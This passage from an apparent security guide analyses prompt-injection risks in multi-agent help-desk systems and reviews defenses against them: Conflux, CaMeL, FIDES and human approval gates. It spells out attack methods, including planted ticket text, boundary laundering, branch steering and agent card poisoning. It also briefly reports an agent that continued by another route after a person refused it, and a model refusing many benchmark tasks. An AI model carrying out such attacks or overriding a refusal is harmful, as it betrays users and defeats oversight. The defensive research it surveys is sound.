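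AGNTCY, an open project that develops identity software for agents, proposes a way for callers to declare which skill, actions and records they intend to use. The receiver could refuse anything beyond the declaration, which could narrow the caller's existing rights but not expand them. Planted text could not widen the declaration if Larkfield's code based it on an employee's original request, but a model that wrote it after reading the ticket might declare what the attacker wanted. As of August 2026, this was only a proposal.

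Version 1.0 lets the receiving agent pause a task and ask for authorization. A caller that is working for another agent can pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. The protocol doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Ghumare adds that credentials should not travel through the chain of agents, because every agent in it could read them.

Agent cards can carry planted text too. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes an attack in which a malicious card leads the calling agent to send users' data to the attacker. The talk *One Agent to Rule Them All* warns against copying an outside agent's card into the orchestrator's instructions. A signature doesn't help if the card's owner is the attacker. It is safer to keep a list of approved outside agents and write their descriptions in-house. A2A has no standard registry,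 so many companies will need their own list anyway.

A partner's agent can also misbehave during a conversation. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 that a malicious agent could add hidden instructions to an A2A session before giving the expected answer. The team found no flaw in the protocol itself and had not seen the attack in real use. It considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents.

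### The case for open discovery

Most of these boundaries make agents less useful. One advantage of open discovery is that teams can reuse agents. If every team can call the same Mail Agent, the company has one set of permissions to review and one place to fix mistakes. Strict separation can leave it with five mail agents, each set up by a different person.

Open discovery also lets agents handle tasks nobody planned for. A Larkfield employee might ask for a list of customers who own a recalled pump, an email to each of them and a record of who replied. With open discovery, the agents might manage this on the first try, whereas with a fixed call list the employee may have to wait for an administrator. If these delays are frequent, staff may ask for a single agent with all the tools, which would remove the boundaries. An attacker could then use a plain indirect injection.

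Open discovery can find an agent for an attacker's planted request just as it does for the employee's recall, because both are tasks nobody planned for. The orchestrator has no reliable way to distinguish them. Open discovery is therefore reasonable between agents that handle only trusted text, but much harder to justify where an agent that reads outsiders' text can reach a powerful tool.

Larkfield could keep discovery on for the six agents that read no outside text. Those six could also call the four that do, as long as the four return only typed fields and can't call or request help from any other agent. The recall would still work up to the point where customers replied, and the Inbox Assistant could then record each reply as a yes or no. But a request to read a complaint and write a suitable answer would need its own workflow, because the answer depends on what the customer wrote.

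## Checking whose text influenced an action before it runs

A help desk can't close every route between its agents, because a ticket reader sometimes has a good reason to call a record editor. The final permission check is still based only on the administrator whose session it is, and an administrator may do almost anything. To stop a planted request at that point, the system must also check who wrote the text that led to it.

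### Everyone who influenced an action must be allowed to take it

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, turn this into a rule: an agent may act only if everyone whose content influenced the action has permission to perform it. They call anyone who can write content, including another agent, a principal. Their definition of what the rule prevents is:

An action *a* at time *t* escalates privilege if some principal *u* in *I*(*a*) lacks the permission *P*ₜ(*u*, *a*).

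*I*(*a*) is the set of principals who influenced action *a*, and *P*ₜ(*u*, *a*) means that the company's access rules let *u* perform *a* when it runs. *I*(*a*) includes the ticket's author, whereas the test in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* compared only the user and the agent.

In effect, the agent keeps only the permissions that all these people share. After an administrator's agent reads a customer's ticket, it has:

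effective permissions = administrator's permissions ∩ customer's permissions

Reading more people's text can only shrink this set. The rule uses the company's existing access controls and doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that a fixed filter that examines only the text and the user's request can't give the same guarantee. If an authorized colleague writes a document in one case and an attacker writes an identical one in another, the filter has to make the same decision both times, so one of those decisions will be wrong.

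### The two-ticket attack under this rule

In Costello's attack, the administrator asks an agent to process the attacker's ticket, INC0000002, whose description contains a planted instruction to retrieve the contents of INC0000001. Once the agent reads the description, the system adds the attacker to the set of influencing principals, which already includes the administrator. The administrator may read INC0000001 but the attacker may not, so the system refuses the read. The variant that gave the attacker the admin role also fails, because the attacker has no right to assign roles.

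The check has to block the read, because the attacker may well have the right to edit their own ticket, and both principals could then pass a check on the final update. But the proof in *Conflux* covers only actions with an outside effect, such as changing a record, and leaves reads to a separate policy. A company that adopted the rule would have to apply it to reads as well.

The order of events matters too. If the administrator had opened INC0000001 earlier in the same conversation, the agent would already have its text when the attacker's ticket arrived. Stopping the agent from copying that text would then require checking who can read the destination. *Conflux* treats that check as a separate decision, and the labels described below handle it directly.

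### How the system knows who influenced an action

Software can't reliably determine which sentence made a model request a particular tool. *Conflux* therefore counts everything the agent has read:

1. The company's systems record who wrote each piece of content.
2. When the agent reads something, its authors join the set.
3. Anything the agent writes inherits the whole set as its authors.
4. Before an action runs, ordinary code checks every principal in the set against the current access rules. It checks again immediately before the action, in case a permission has changed.

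If the system doesn't know who wrote something, it treats the whole set as unknown and refuses the action.

The third step matters most when one agent passes work to another. If the Ticket Sorter summarizes a customer's ticket and the system records only the Ticket Sorter as the author, the customer drops out of the set, and a later action based on the summary passes the check. The proof assumes this never happens. It also models a single agent influenced by several people, not agents that delegate to one another, so the rule can work against second-order injection only if the system carries the full list of authors through every handover.

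People who fill in a web form have no account to check. In a worked example, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat an outside document as coming from an "external" principal who has no right to create calendar events, so the agent can't create one after reading it. Larkfield could treat its web forms and incoming email the same way. It should treat an email as coming from a known customer only if the mail server has authenticated the sender, since anyone can fake a sender address.

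Another approach is to measure influence by removing a piece of text, running the model again and comparing the decisions. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) explains that this is a poor basis for permission because a ticket is supposed to affect what a ticket agent does, so a strong effect doesn't indicate an attack. The paper cites an experiment by Ahad and colleagues with 24 matched cases, in which only the source of a required value changed, while the permission, the action and its effect stayed the same. The measured influence moved toward the range typical of attacks in every case.

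### What the evaluation covered

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of deciding who counts as an influence on an action, using 351 simulated cases that did not involve a language model. The system could complete the task securely in 208 cases and should refuse in 95. The other 48 were open to attack.

| Who counts as an influence | Average number of principals | Attacks allowed | Legitimate tasks refused |
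|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person making the request | 1.00 | 48 of 48 | 0 of 208 |
| Everyone who could have written the content | 8.62 | 0 of 48 | 35 of 208 |
| Only the authenticated authors | 3.08 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 208 |

The top row corresponds to on-behalf-of authorization. In the middle row, the company knows who had editing rights but not who used them, and the system refuses about 17% of legitimate tasks. Good records of authorship are therefore worth having before a company tries this.

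These results come from testing the rule's logic, and the zeros largely follow from its definition. A program also tried every possible sequence of actions in five small models of the system and found no violation. Neither test shows how the rule would perform on a working help desk. The researchers also ran AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while planted text tries to divert them, but only on tasks that read data. No live attack tried to change anything, so it is unknown how often the rule would interfere with ordinary work with a real model.

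### When the rule blocks legitimate work

Suppose a customer writes to Larkfield to complain that it charged them twice for a pump. A clerk who is authorized to issue refunds asks an agent to read the complaint and resolve it. The system blocks the refund because the customer's text influenced the decision and the customer isn't authorized to issue refunds. This is a serious drawback, since much of a help desk's work is acting on what customers write.

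Buckley and Schroeder de Witt mainly propose planning the order in which the agent reads and acts. If the clerk already knows the order number, the agent can issue the refund first, then read the complaint to draft a reply. It could also read the complaint in a separate branch that doesn't affect the refund. This works only if the action doesn't depend on the text. They acknowledge that no acceptable plan exists when a single action needs input from two people who don't both have permission.

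They also describe delegation, in which the clerk could give the customer permission for one refund on one order, with an expiry date. That would suit this case, but their current system doesn't enable it. Better records of authorship wouldn't help, because the customer did write the complaint.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid a similar problem in a system that labels data as trusted or untrusted. A person can endorse a piece of text, and the agent then treats it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But the endorsement covers the whole text, including any planted request the person overlooked. For a refund, it would be safer for the clerk to read the complaint and type the order number and amount into a new request, so that the customer's text never reaches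 the agent that pays.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading

*Conflux* lets outside text influence an agent's choices, then restricts what the agent may do. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, instead fixes the plan in advance, as the previous section described. A second model with no tools handles the outside text.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a three-step plan. The plan reads the messages in a chat channel, has the second model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a note about a meeting. Text planted in the channel can't add a step, much as a value can't change the structure of a parameterized query. But the planted text could make the second model return the attacker's address, and the plan would then send the note there.

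CaMeL has a separate protection against this. The program that runs the plan tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags. For instance, a policy could reject any recipient whose address came from the chat channel. CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add actions to the plan, but protecting the values inside those actions depends on someone writing good policies for each tool.

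#### Why protecting each agent is not enough

CaMeL's guarantee is for one agent, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows that it can fail when several protected agents work together. In its demonstration, a user asks an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, which contains planted text, and both that agent and the orchestrator follow their plans correctly. The orchestrator then pastes the summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treats the whole request as its user's instruction and plans from it, so it also emails the applicants' data to an outsider.

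The paper calls this boundary laundering, a second-order injection in which every agent works as designed. A fix called multi-CaMeL splits each call into an instruction and a set of data. The instruction must not contain anything derived from a tool's output, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's planning model.

The researchers tested this on five models, with 949 attacks for each model and setup. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past CaMeL alone used boundary laundering. Results without CaMeL varied widely by model, with 36.1% of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. This benchmark therefore can't show how much CaMeL adds against a determined attacker who targets a newer model. The better argument for multi-CaMeL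 is that it blocks boundary laundering whichever model the company uses.

Multi-CaMeL has two gaps that matter for a company's agents. It covers agents arranged in a tree, where each has one parent, but not agents that communicate through shared records, like Larkfield's Lead Scorer and Mail Agent. It also inherits a flaw that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies in CaMeL: a value can keep its "trusted" tag even when an untrusted condition determined it.

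### FIDES: labels that travel with the data

Microsoft's FIDES lets the agent choose its steps as it goes and tracks what has affected each choice. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from both is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and anything derived from two sources keeps only the people on both lists. Code outside the model then enforces two policies:

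- An agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data affected the decision.
- An agent may send data only to people on its list of readers.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates the second policy with an agent that answers Alex's email. The agent reads a message from Priya containing sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures. The permitted readers of a reply based on both messages are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without review.

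This policy also stops the two-ticket attack, even if the administrator opened the private ticket first. The attacker can read INC0000002 but not INC0000001, so the policy bars the agent from copying text from INC0000001 into INC0000002.

If the agent read every ticket directly, the first one would make the rest of the conversation untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the main model, as in the Dual LLM pattern. The main model can send a question about the text to a second model that has no tools. If the answer can only be yes or no, the company may choose to let it affect an action. For example, an agent could check whether a customer reports a double charge and start a refund if the answer is yes, although this would also start a refund for a customer who lies.

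In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its policies on. Planted text could still change the wording of a summary. FIDES's guarantee also covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent used may be able to infer something about what it read.

Companies can already try this. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for developers. The default setting needs attention because the framework treats data from any unlabeled tool as trusted and public.

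A badly chosen label can also undo the protection. Microsoft worked with GitHub on a server that labels content from private code repositories as trusted. A help desk that copied this approach would trust a customer's ticket because it sits in an internal system, even though an outsider wrote it. Labels for company records should depend on who wrote the text rather than where the company stores it.

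### The cost in completed tasks

Both CaMeL and FIDES prevent agents from finishing some legitimate tasks. The table shows how many each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defense | Model | Tasks | Completed without the defense | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | GPT-4o | AgentDojo, office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | AgentDojo, banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
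| CaMeL in each agent | GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo, split among several agents | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| CaMeL in each agent | GPT-5.5 | The same | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | GPT-5.5 | The same | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| Multi-CaMeL | Claude Fable 5 | The same, leaving out tasks it refused | 91.1% | 84.4% |

The drop in performance is smaller with stronger models, which are better at planning for data they haven't seen. The last row needs some caution, since Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack, perhaps because it recognized the benchmark. The CaMeL tests also ran without policies on values, and adding those policies could block more work.

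Many of FIDES's failures in banking happened by design, because the tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies forbid. A company whose agents mostly do that kind of work should expect a drop in completed tasks closer to the banking figure than to the office one.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to the defenses, because a careful company wouldn't let an undefended agent act without approval. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, they measured the share of AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without help from a person. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%. FIDES finished 50.1%, and a new version called Prudentia, which tells the planning model about the labels and policies, finished 59.1%. The argument is sound for agents with powerful tools, where the realistic alternative is a person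 approving every action.

### Other work from 2026

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) pointed out that CaMeL's plans are hard to check in advance because they are written in Python. Nikolaou and colleagues partly address this by translating each plan into a simpler model and testing it against the company's rules before any tool runs. In their example, a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. With CaMeL alone, a missing approval would be detected only when the agent reached that step. Their check rejects the plan before it runs and gives the planning model feedback on what to fix.

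Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, extended fixed plans to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. They also found a weakness they call branch steering, in which planted content makes the agent take a harmful path that the plan already allows. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included closing such notices. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) addresses this weakness by setting limits for each branch in advance, and it provides a benchmark of 101 tasks.

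Branch steering can also happen at help desks, because a customer can choose a branch by describing the right kind of problem. Whoever approves such a plan should check that every branch is safe for a stranger to trigger.

### Simpler checks: Google's refund agent

A company can also write fixed rules for particular tools without tracking influence. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, published an example built around a customer support agent that issues refunds. A customer with a damaged $149 order asks for $10,000 and tries to make the agent run code that reveals the server's secrets. Their design assumes that the model may be fooled and puts three protections outside it:

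- The agent signs every change to the database with its own key, and the database rejects unsigned changes.
- Any code the agent writes runs in an isolated environment with no network access.
- A gateway checks incoming prompts and outgoing database changes against fixed rules.

The gateway should stop the $10,000 refund. Signing wouldn't prevent it, because a fooled agent would sign the refund with its genuine key. Signatures help afterwards by showing which agent made a change and whether anyone altered it later.

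The sample gateway is too weak to copy unchanged. Its list of suspicious phrases doesn't match the post's own example attack, which has an extra word in the key phrase and writes the amount without cents. The rule for database changes would catch the $10,000 refund because it requires the text "149.00" to appear somewhere in the command, but a command that set a refund above $149.00 and mentioned 149.00 elsewhere would pass.

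The idea is still good, but a proper version would look up the order, compare the refund with what the customer paid, and send the money only to the original payment method. Larkfield could add these checks to its Refund Agent far more easily than it could record who wrote every piece of text. Such rules suit actions with clear limits, like refunds, but are harder to write for a tool that edits free text, where a harmful change can look like a harmless one.

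### Harmful actions the attacker is entitled to take

None of these designs stops an attacker from misusing permissions they already have. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge that their rule prevents people from gaining permissions but does not stop them from causing harm. If Larkfield lets customers cancel their own orders and open tickets, planted text could make an agent open hundreds of tickets, and each request would pass every check on influence.

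The problem is worse with insiders. Suppose a technician who is allowed to edit service records plants text that makes an administrator's agent falsify one. Both people have permission to edit the record, so the action runs, and an ordinary log may show only the administrator's name. With a record of whose text influenced the action, an investigator could at least see that the technician's text was involved.

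Permission for a type of action doesn't show that the action's details are reasonable. A clerk may have the right to issue refunds, but *Conflux* still needs separate checks on the amount and recipient. Its proof also doesn't cover sending messages. Someone can influence an agent without writing anything, for example by controlling a mail gateway that delivers one of two conflicting messages and drops the other.

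False information is the hardest case. *Standing, Not Truth* describes an attack on an agent that chooses between two permitted software packages. A planted claim changes which one the agent picks, without adding an action or breaking a permission. Similarly, a supplier could write profile notes that make Larkfield's Supplier Checker recommend that supplier over a better competitor. The supplier is allowed to write those notes and the agent is supposed to use them, so Larkfield would have to check whether they are true.

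## Requiring human approval for privileged actions

A human reviewer can sometimes tell whether a permitted action makes sense, which checks on permissions and influence can't do. The tool must wait for the reviewer's approval, and the reviewer must be able to see what led to the request. Many agent platforms already offer approval, so it is easier to adopt than tracking every author. But people approve most of the requests they see, so approval works best when it is limited to a few dangerous tools and the approval screen shows the facts needed to decide.

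### What supervised mode does

ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that the platform holds an agent's call to a supervised tool until a person approves it. By the time the approval prompt appears, the model has already chosen the tool and its inputs, so the reviewer has the last chance to stop an injected request.

ServiceNow stores the mode on the link between an agent and a tool, according to its developer guide, *AiAgent*. The same update tool can therefore wait for approval on one agent and run freely on another, so an auditor has to check every pair. For agents built in code, the default mode is "copilot", which appears to mean supervised. But a developer who copies the guide's full example, an agent that collects news from the web, will set every tool to "autopilot", including one that saves articles to a database.

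AppOmni advises supervising any tool that sends email or that creates, reads, updates or deletes records. At a minimum, approval should cover tools that write records, assign roles or send messages, on every agent that outside text can reach, directly or through another agent. In the two-ticket attack, the Record Management agent's update tool needed approval, because supervising only the ticket reader's tools would have let the update run without it. Approval works only while the property that overrides supervised mode is off.

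Some tools with write access can safely run without human approval. For example, an attacker who plants text can do little with a tool that can only set a ticket's category from a fixed list.

### ServiceNow, Request Resolver and Azure SRE Agent

Other vendors use similar names for quite different checks.

| Product and mode | What a person approves | What runs without approval | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
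| ServiceNow, supervised | Each call to a supervised tool | Tools in autonomous mode | The person in the conversation, or a named user in an automated flow |
| Atlassian's Request Resolver, supervised | A plan for the whole ticket | The plan's steps, unless the agent pauses | A team member |
| Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, review | Changes to Azure infrastructure | Emails, Teams posts and queries to outside data sources | An SRE Agent Administrator |

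Request Resolver is an agent that works on tickets in Jira Service Management. Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver* describes how the agent proposes a plan, waits for someone to select "Start Plan", and then carries out the steps in order. A reviewer who sees the whole plan may notice a step that doesn't belong. But a short description such as "update the ticket" could hide a harmful detail, and no one has to approve that step separately.

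In both of its modes, Request Resolver pauses at steps where it has low confidence. Atlassian says these can include irreversible actions, such as deleting files or sending external emails. Its examples don't include copying private text into a customer's ticket, which can't be undone once the customer has read it. Atlassian recommends autonomous mode for app and group access requests that are unlikely to involve sensitive data and likely to have a consistent plan. This is questionable because granting access is one of the actions an attacker most wants. A company should require human approval for access to any group that can use administrative tools or see private records.

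Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs problems with cloud services. Microsoft's *Run Modes* states that review mode shows approve and deny buttons only for infrastructure operations, such as restarting an app. An administrator who sees these prompts could wrongly assume that the agent also needs permission to send an email. Separate Tool Access Policies can allow a tool, deny it or require approval.

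The defaults need checking too. A new SRE Agent starts in review mode, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to autonomous, even though Microsoft recommends review for production incidents. An older copy of Microsoft's documentation listed review as the default for incident response plans, so a company can't rely on what it read when it set up the agent.

### What the approver needs to see

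*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the content of a prompt affects approval. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then requests approval to send that file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the final request looks wrong.

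They gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and collected 960 decisions.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
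| The same facts, with related steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Organizing them produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, 7 of 30 unsafe actions were approved under each of the two fullest prompts, which is a concern for requests that pass through several agents.

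To catch a cross-agent injection, an approver needs to know the original request, which agent is now acting, the exact record and change, and where the instruction came from. A useless prompt for the two-ticket attack might read, "The Record Management agent is ready to update INC0000002. Proceed?" The statement is true, and an update seems normal because the administrator has just asked an agent to process that ticket.

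A useful prompt would contain something like this:

| Fact | What the prompt shows |
|---|---|
| **Original request** | "Categorize INC0000002" |
| **Agent now acting** | Record Management agent, called to help the categorizing agent |
| **Exact change** | Replace the description of INC0000002 with the description of INC0000001, which the author of INC0000002 can't open |
| **Source of the instruction** | Not in your request. Since then, the agents have read a description written by the customer who opened INC0000002 |

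The first and third rows expose the attack, because categorizing one ticket doesn't require another ticket's text. The second row alone would raise little suspicion, since agents often call each other. The fourth names the author whose text the approver should investigate. Hossain and colleagues didn't test the effect of naming an author, so the argument for including that row is based on how the attack works.

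Ordinary code has to fill in the facts in the approval prompt from the system's records. If the agent writes the prompt, planted text can make it describe a theft as a routine correction. The prompt should list all the outside text the agents have read since the user's request, because any of it may have led to the requested action. The platform should run the action with exactly the inputs the person approved, and require a new approval if they change.

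When a reviewer refuses an action, the whole task should stop. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and the agent carried on with another approach. After an injection, the planted text is still in the agent's prompt, so if only one call is blocked, the agent may try a different tool.

### Approvals become routine

People who approve actions all day tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early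 in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to emphasize the failures of manual approval. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. But the decline within sessions is hard to dismiss. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes production changes.

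Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that people outside software also approve too much. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. Almost a third of these approvals were for a fairly harmless call to an airport, but 12 of the 34 let the assistant read their private messages.

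The unsafe approval rates in these three studies range from 24% to 86%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but one likely reason for the range is how often participants saw a bad request. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were malicious, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Help desk staff also see mostly ordinary requests, so a company shouldn't expect their unsafe approval rate to be as low as 24%.

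Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. In another group in Yan's study, participants set their own rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they still approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were shown. This isn't a clean comparison, because their rules determined which actions they saw, but it is a reason to improve the prompts too.

Poor approval prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear.

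Microsoft advises customers to spend two to four weeks reviewing SRE Agent's recommendations, then switch the patterns they always approve to autonomous mode. But *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. A few weeks without an attack also reveal little about how a tool would behave during one. Before removing the approval requirement, a company should check what the tool could do if given hostile inputs.

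Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long-term use of AI systems also weakens the skills that oversight requires. An approver who no longer handles tickets may not recognize an odd change. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure this effect in help desks, but having approvers process some tickets themselves would be an easy precaution.

Even careful approvers will miss some attacks if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose an approver lets through 24.2% of unsafe requests and each decision is independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is:

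1 − (1 − 0.242)⁵ ≈ 75%

The first refusal should therefore alert the security team, who can suspend the account that wrote the text before the attacker files more tickets.

### When a read is the leak

Approval systems often don't require approval for reads. According to the older Azure documentation, SRE Agent in review mode needs consent to write but can read anything its permissions allow without asking.

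Requiring human approval for privileged actions is safe only if the agent cannot pass on what it reads without approval. An approval rule covering tools that write or send data would not have stopped the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce, which sent data out in an image URL.

An approval rule can let an agent read the record it is working on and require approval for private records that the user's request didn't mention. This is better than requiring approval for every read, which would produce too many approval requests to be useful. In the two-ticket attack, the rule would have triggered a request when an agent tried to open INC0000001.

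### When nobody is there to approve

When a new record, an incoming email or a schedule triggers a ServiceNow agent, no user is present to answer an approval prompt.

One solution is to send the decision to a named person. ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action* describes a "Support User" who reviews the agent's work in an automated flow, which pauses until that person responds. The Support User field is optional, so an auditor should confirm that each supervised flow names someone who is available. This person didn't make the original request, so the approval prompt has to include why the agent started and what it was supposed to do.

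If nobody responds to an approval request, the action should expire without running. At Larkfield, the Mail Agent could draft follow-up emails overnight and leave them for staff to send in the morning. An agent whose work can't wait should have a narrower tool that doesn't need approval.

### When the attacker can also approve

BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), which AppOmni described in January 2026, was an authentication flaw in ServiceNow and involved no planted text. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), someone without a login could impersonate another user and do anything that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow fixed its hosted instances in October 2025 and gave updates to customers who host their own. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

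Requiring approval doesn't help if an attacker impersonating the user can also approve the action, as in AppOmni's demonstration. For role assignments and similar actions, the approver should have to log in again through a separate channel. A second approver in the same chat would not be enough if the attacker could impersonate that person too.

The software also has to verify that an approval is genuine and belongs to the action it is about to run. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), Google's ADK allowed forged tool confirmations because it didn't verify them properly, and Google fixed the flaw in version 2.5.0.

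### What approval costs

The staff time needed for approvals is:

minutes per day = actions per day × share gated × seconds per approval ÷ 60

Suppose Larkfield's agents take 2,000 actions a day. The table uses the median times for the shortest and the best-organized prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study.

| Share gated | Approvals per day | Short prompt, 16.3 seconds | Full prompt, 33.2 seconds |
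|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, 100% | 2,000 | 9.1 hours | 18.4 hours |
| All writes and messages, 20% | 400 | 1.8 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Only the most dangerous actions, 2% | 40 | 11 minutes | 22 minutes |

The full prompt takes about twice as long as the short one, but 40 actions with full prompts take only a fifth of the time of 400 with short ones. Two people could split the 40 and see 20 each, well below the 50 at which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing. These figures leave out interruptions and the time customers spend waiting.

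To get down to 2%, Larkfield would require approval for new roles, large refunds, free-text record edits and emails that contain text from private records. ServiceNow sets the approval mode for each tool, regardless of what a call contains, so Larkfield would have to split its broad tools. For example, a tool that can only change a ticket's category or priority could run autonomously, while another that edits descriptions would wait for approval.

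## Testing a deployment and monitoring it in use

Even if Larkfield narrows its agents' permissions, separates its teams and trains its approvers, it has to run a test to find out whether a stranger's text can get from the web form to the Mail Agent. Published experiments can help it design that test, but their success rates range from zero to 100% and are a poor guide to any particular help desk.

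### What experiments have measured

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a system of six agents that analyzes financial documents. They tried 14 types of attack with 50 texts each, and counted a success when an agent acted outside its permitted scope. The average rates for their four groups of attacks were:

- **direct**, where the attacker types into the system: 19%
- **indirect**, where the text arrives in a document or other tool output: 43%
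- **inter-agent**, where it travels in a message from one agent to another: 31%
- **cascading**, where it manipulates how the orchestrator assigns work or combines results: 28%

A second-order injection starts as an indirect attack and continues as an inter-agent one, so neither figure gives its success rate. The numbers are also probably too high for current systems, because the three models date from 2024 and Paul and Nandy report only the highest rate among them. With 50 trials, the 48% they measured for poisoned documents is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 61%.

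In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) ran their main multi-agent tests on a small, older model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. A root agent passed file requests to a file agent, which was instructed not to open sensitive files. A plain request for a file of secret settings worked in 2 of 5 runs. When the researchers added that the file was safe to read, the request worked in all 5, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. They typed these requests themselves, so the tests involved no planted text.

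*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) had already demonstrated attacks on several multi-agent frameworks using text planted in untrusted content, such as web pages.

The closest laboratory match to the ticket attack is in *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026). An orchestrator directs one agent that queries an employee database and another that sends email. Only privileged users can reach a private table of Social Security numbers. The attacker plants text in the department name, which is a public field. When a privileged user asks an ordinary question about an employee, the database agent reads the planted text, fetches the private numbers and gets the orchestrator to have the email agent send them out.

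They ran this 3,000 times on each of five models from 2025, using 20 planted texts, five user questions and three sizes of database. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once every 4 to 9 runs, depending on the database and on how much the attacker knew about it. GPT-4.1 leaked them once every 17 to 56 runs. o4-mini leaked them once in all 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them.

Claude Sonnet 4's clean record depended on the rest of the system. When it was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the workers, the attack succeeded once in 6 to 16 runs. The weaker model had reworded the planted request, and Naik and colleagues report that this hid its purpose from the orchestrator. In a version without an email agent, the attacker wanted the system to copy the private data into the public table, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so once in 78 to 500 runs. That version is more like the two-ticket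 attack, and a test that checked only for outgoing email would have missed the copying.

Newer models do better on fixed tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, for example, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without extra defenses. The paper warns against treating this result as general robustness, because an attacker who adapts to the model may do better than the benchmark's attacks. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that current coding agents mostly refused harmful requests they read directly but carried out the same requests through a second agent.

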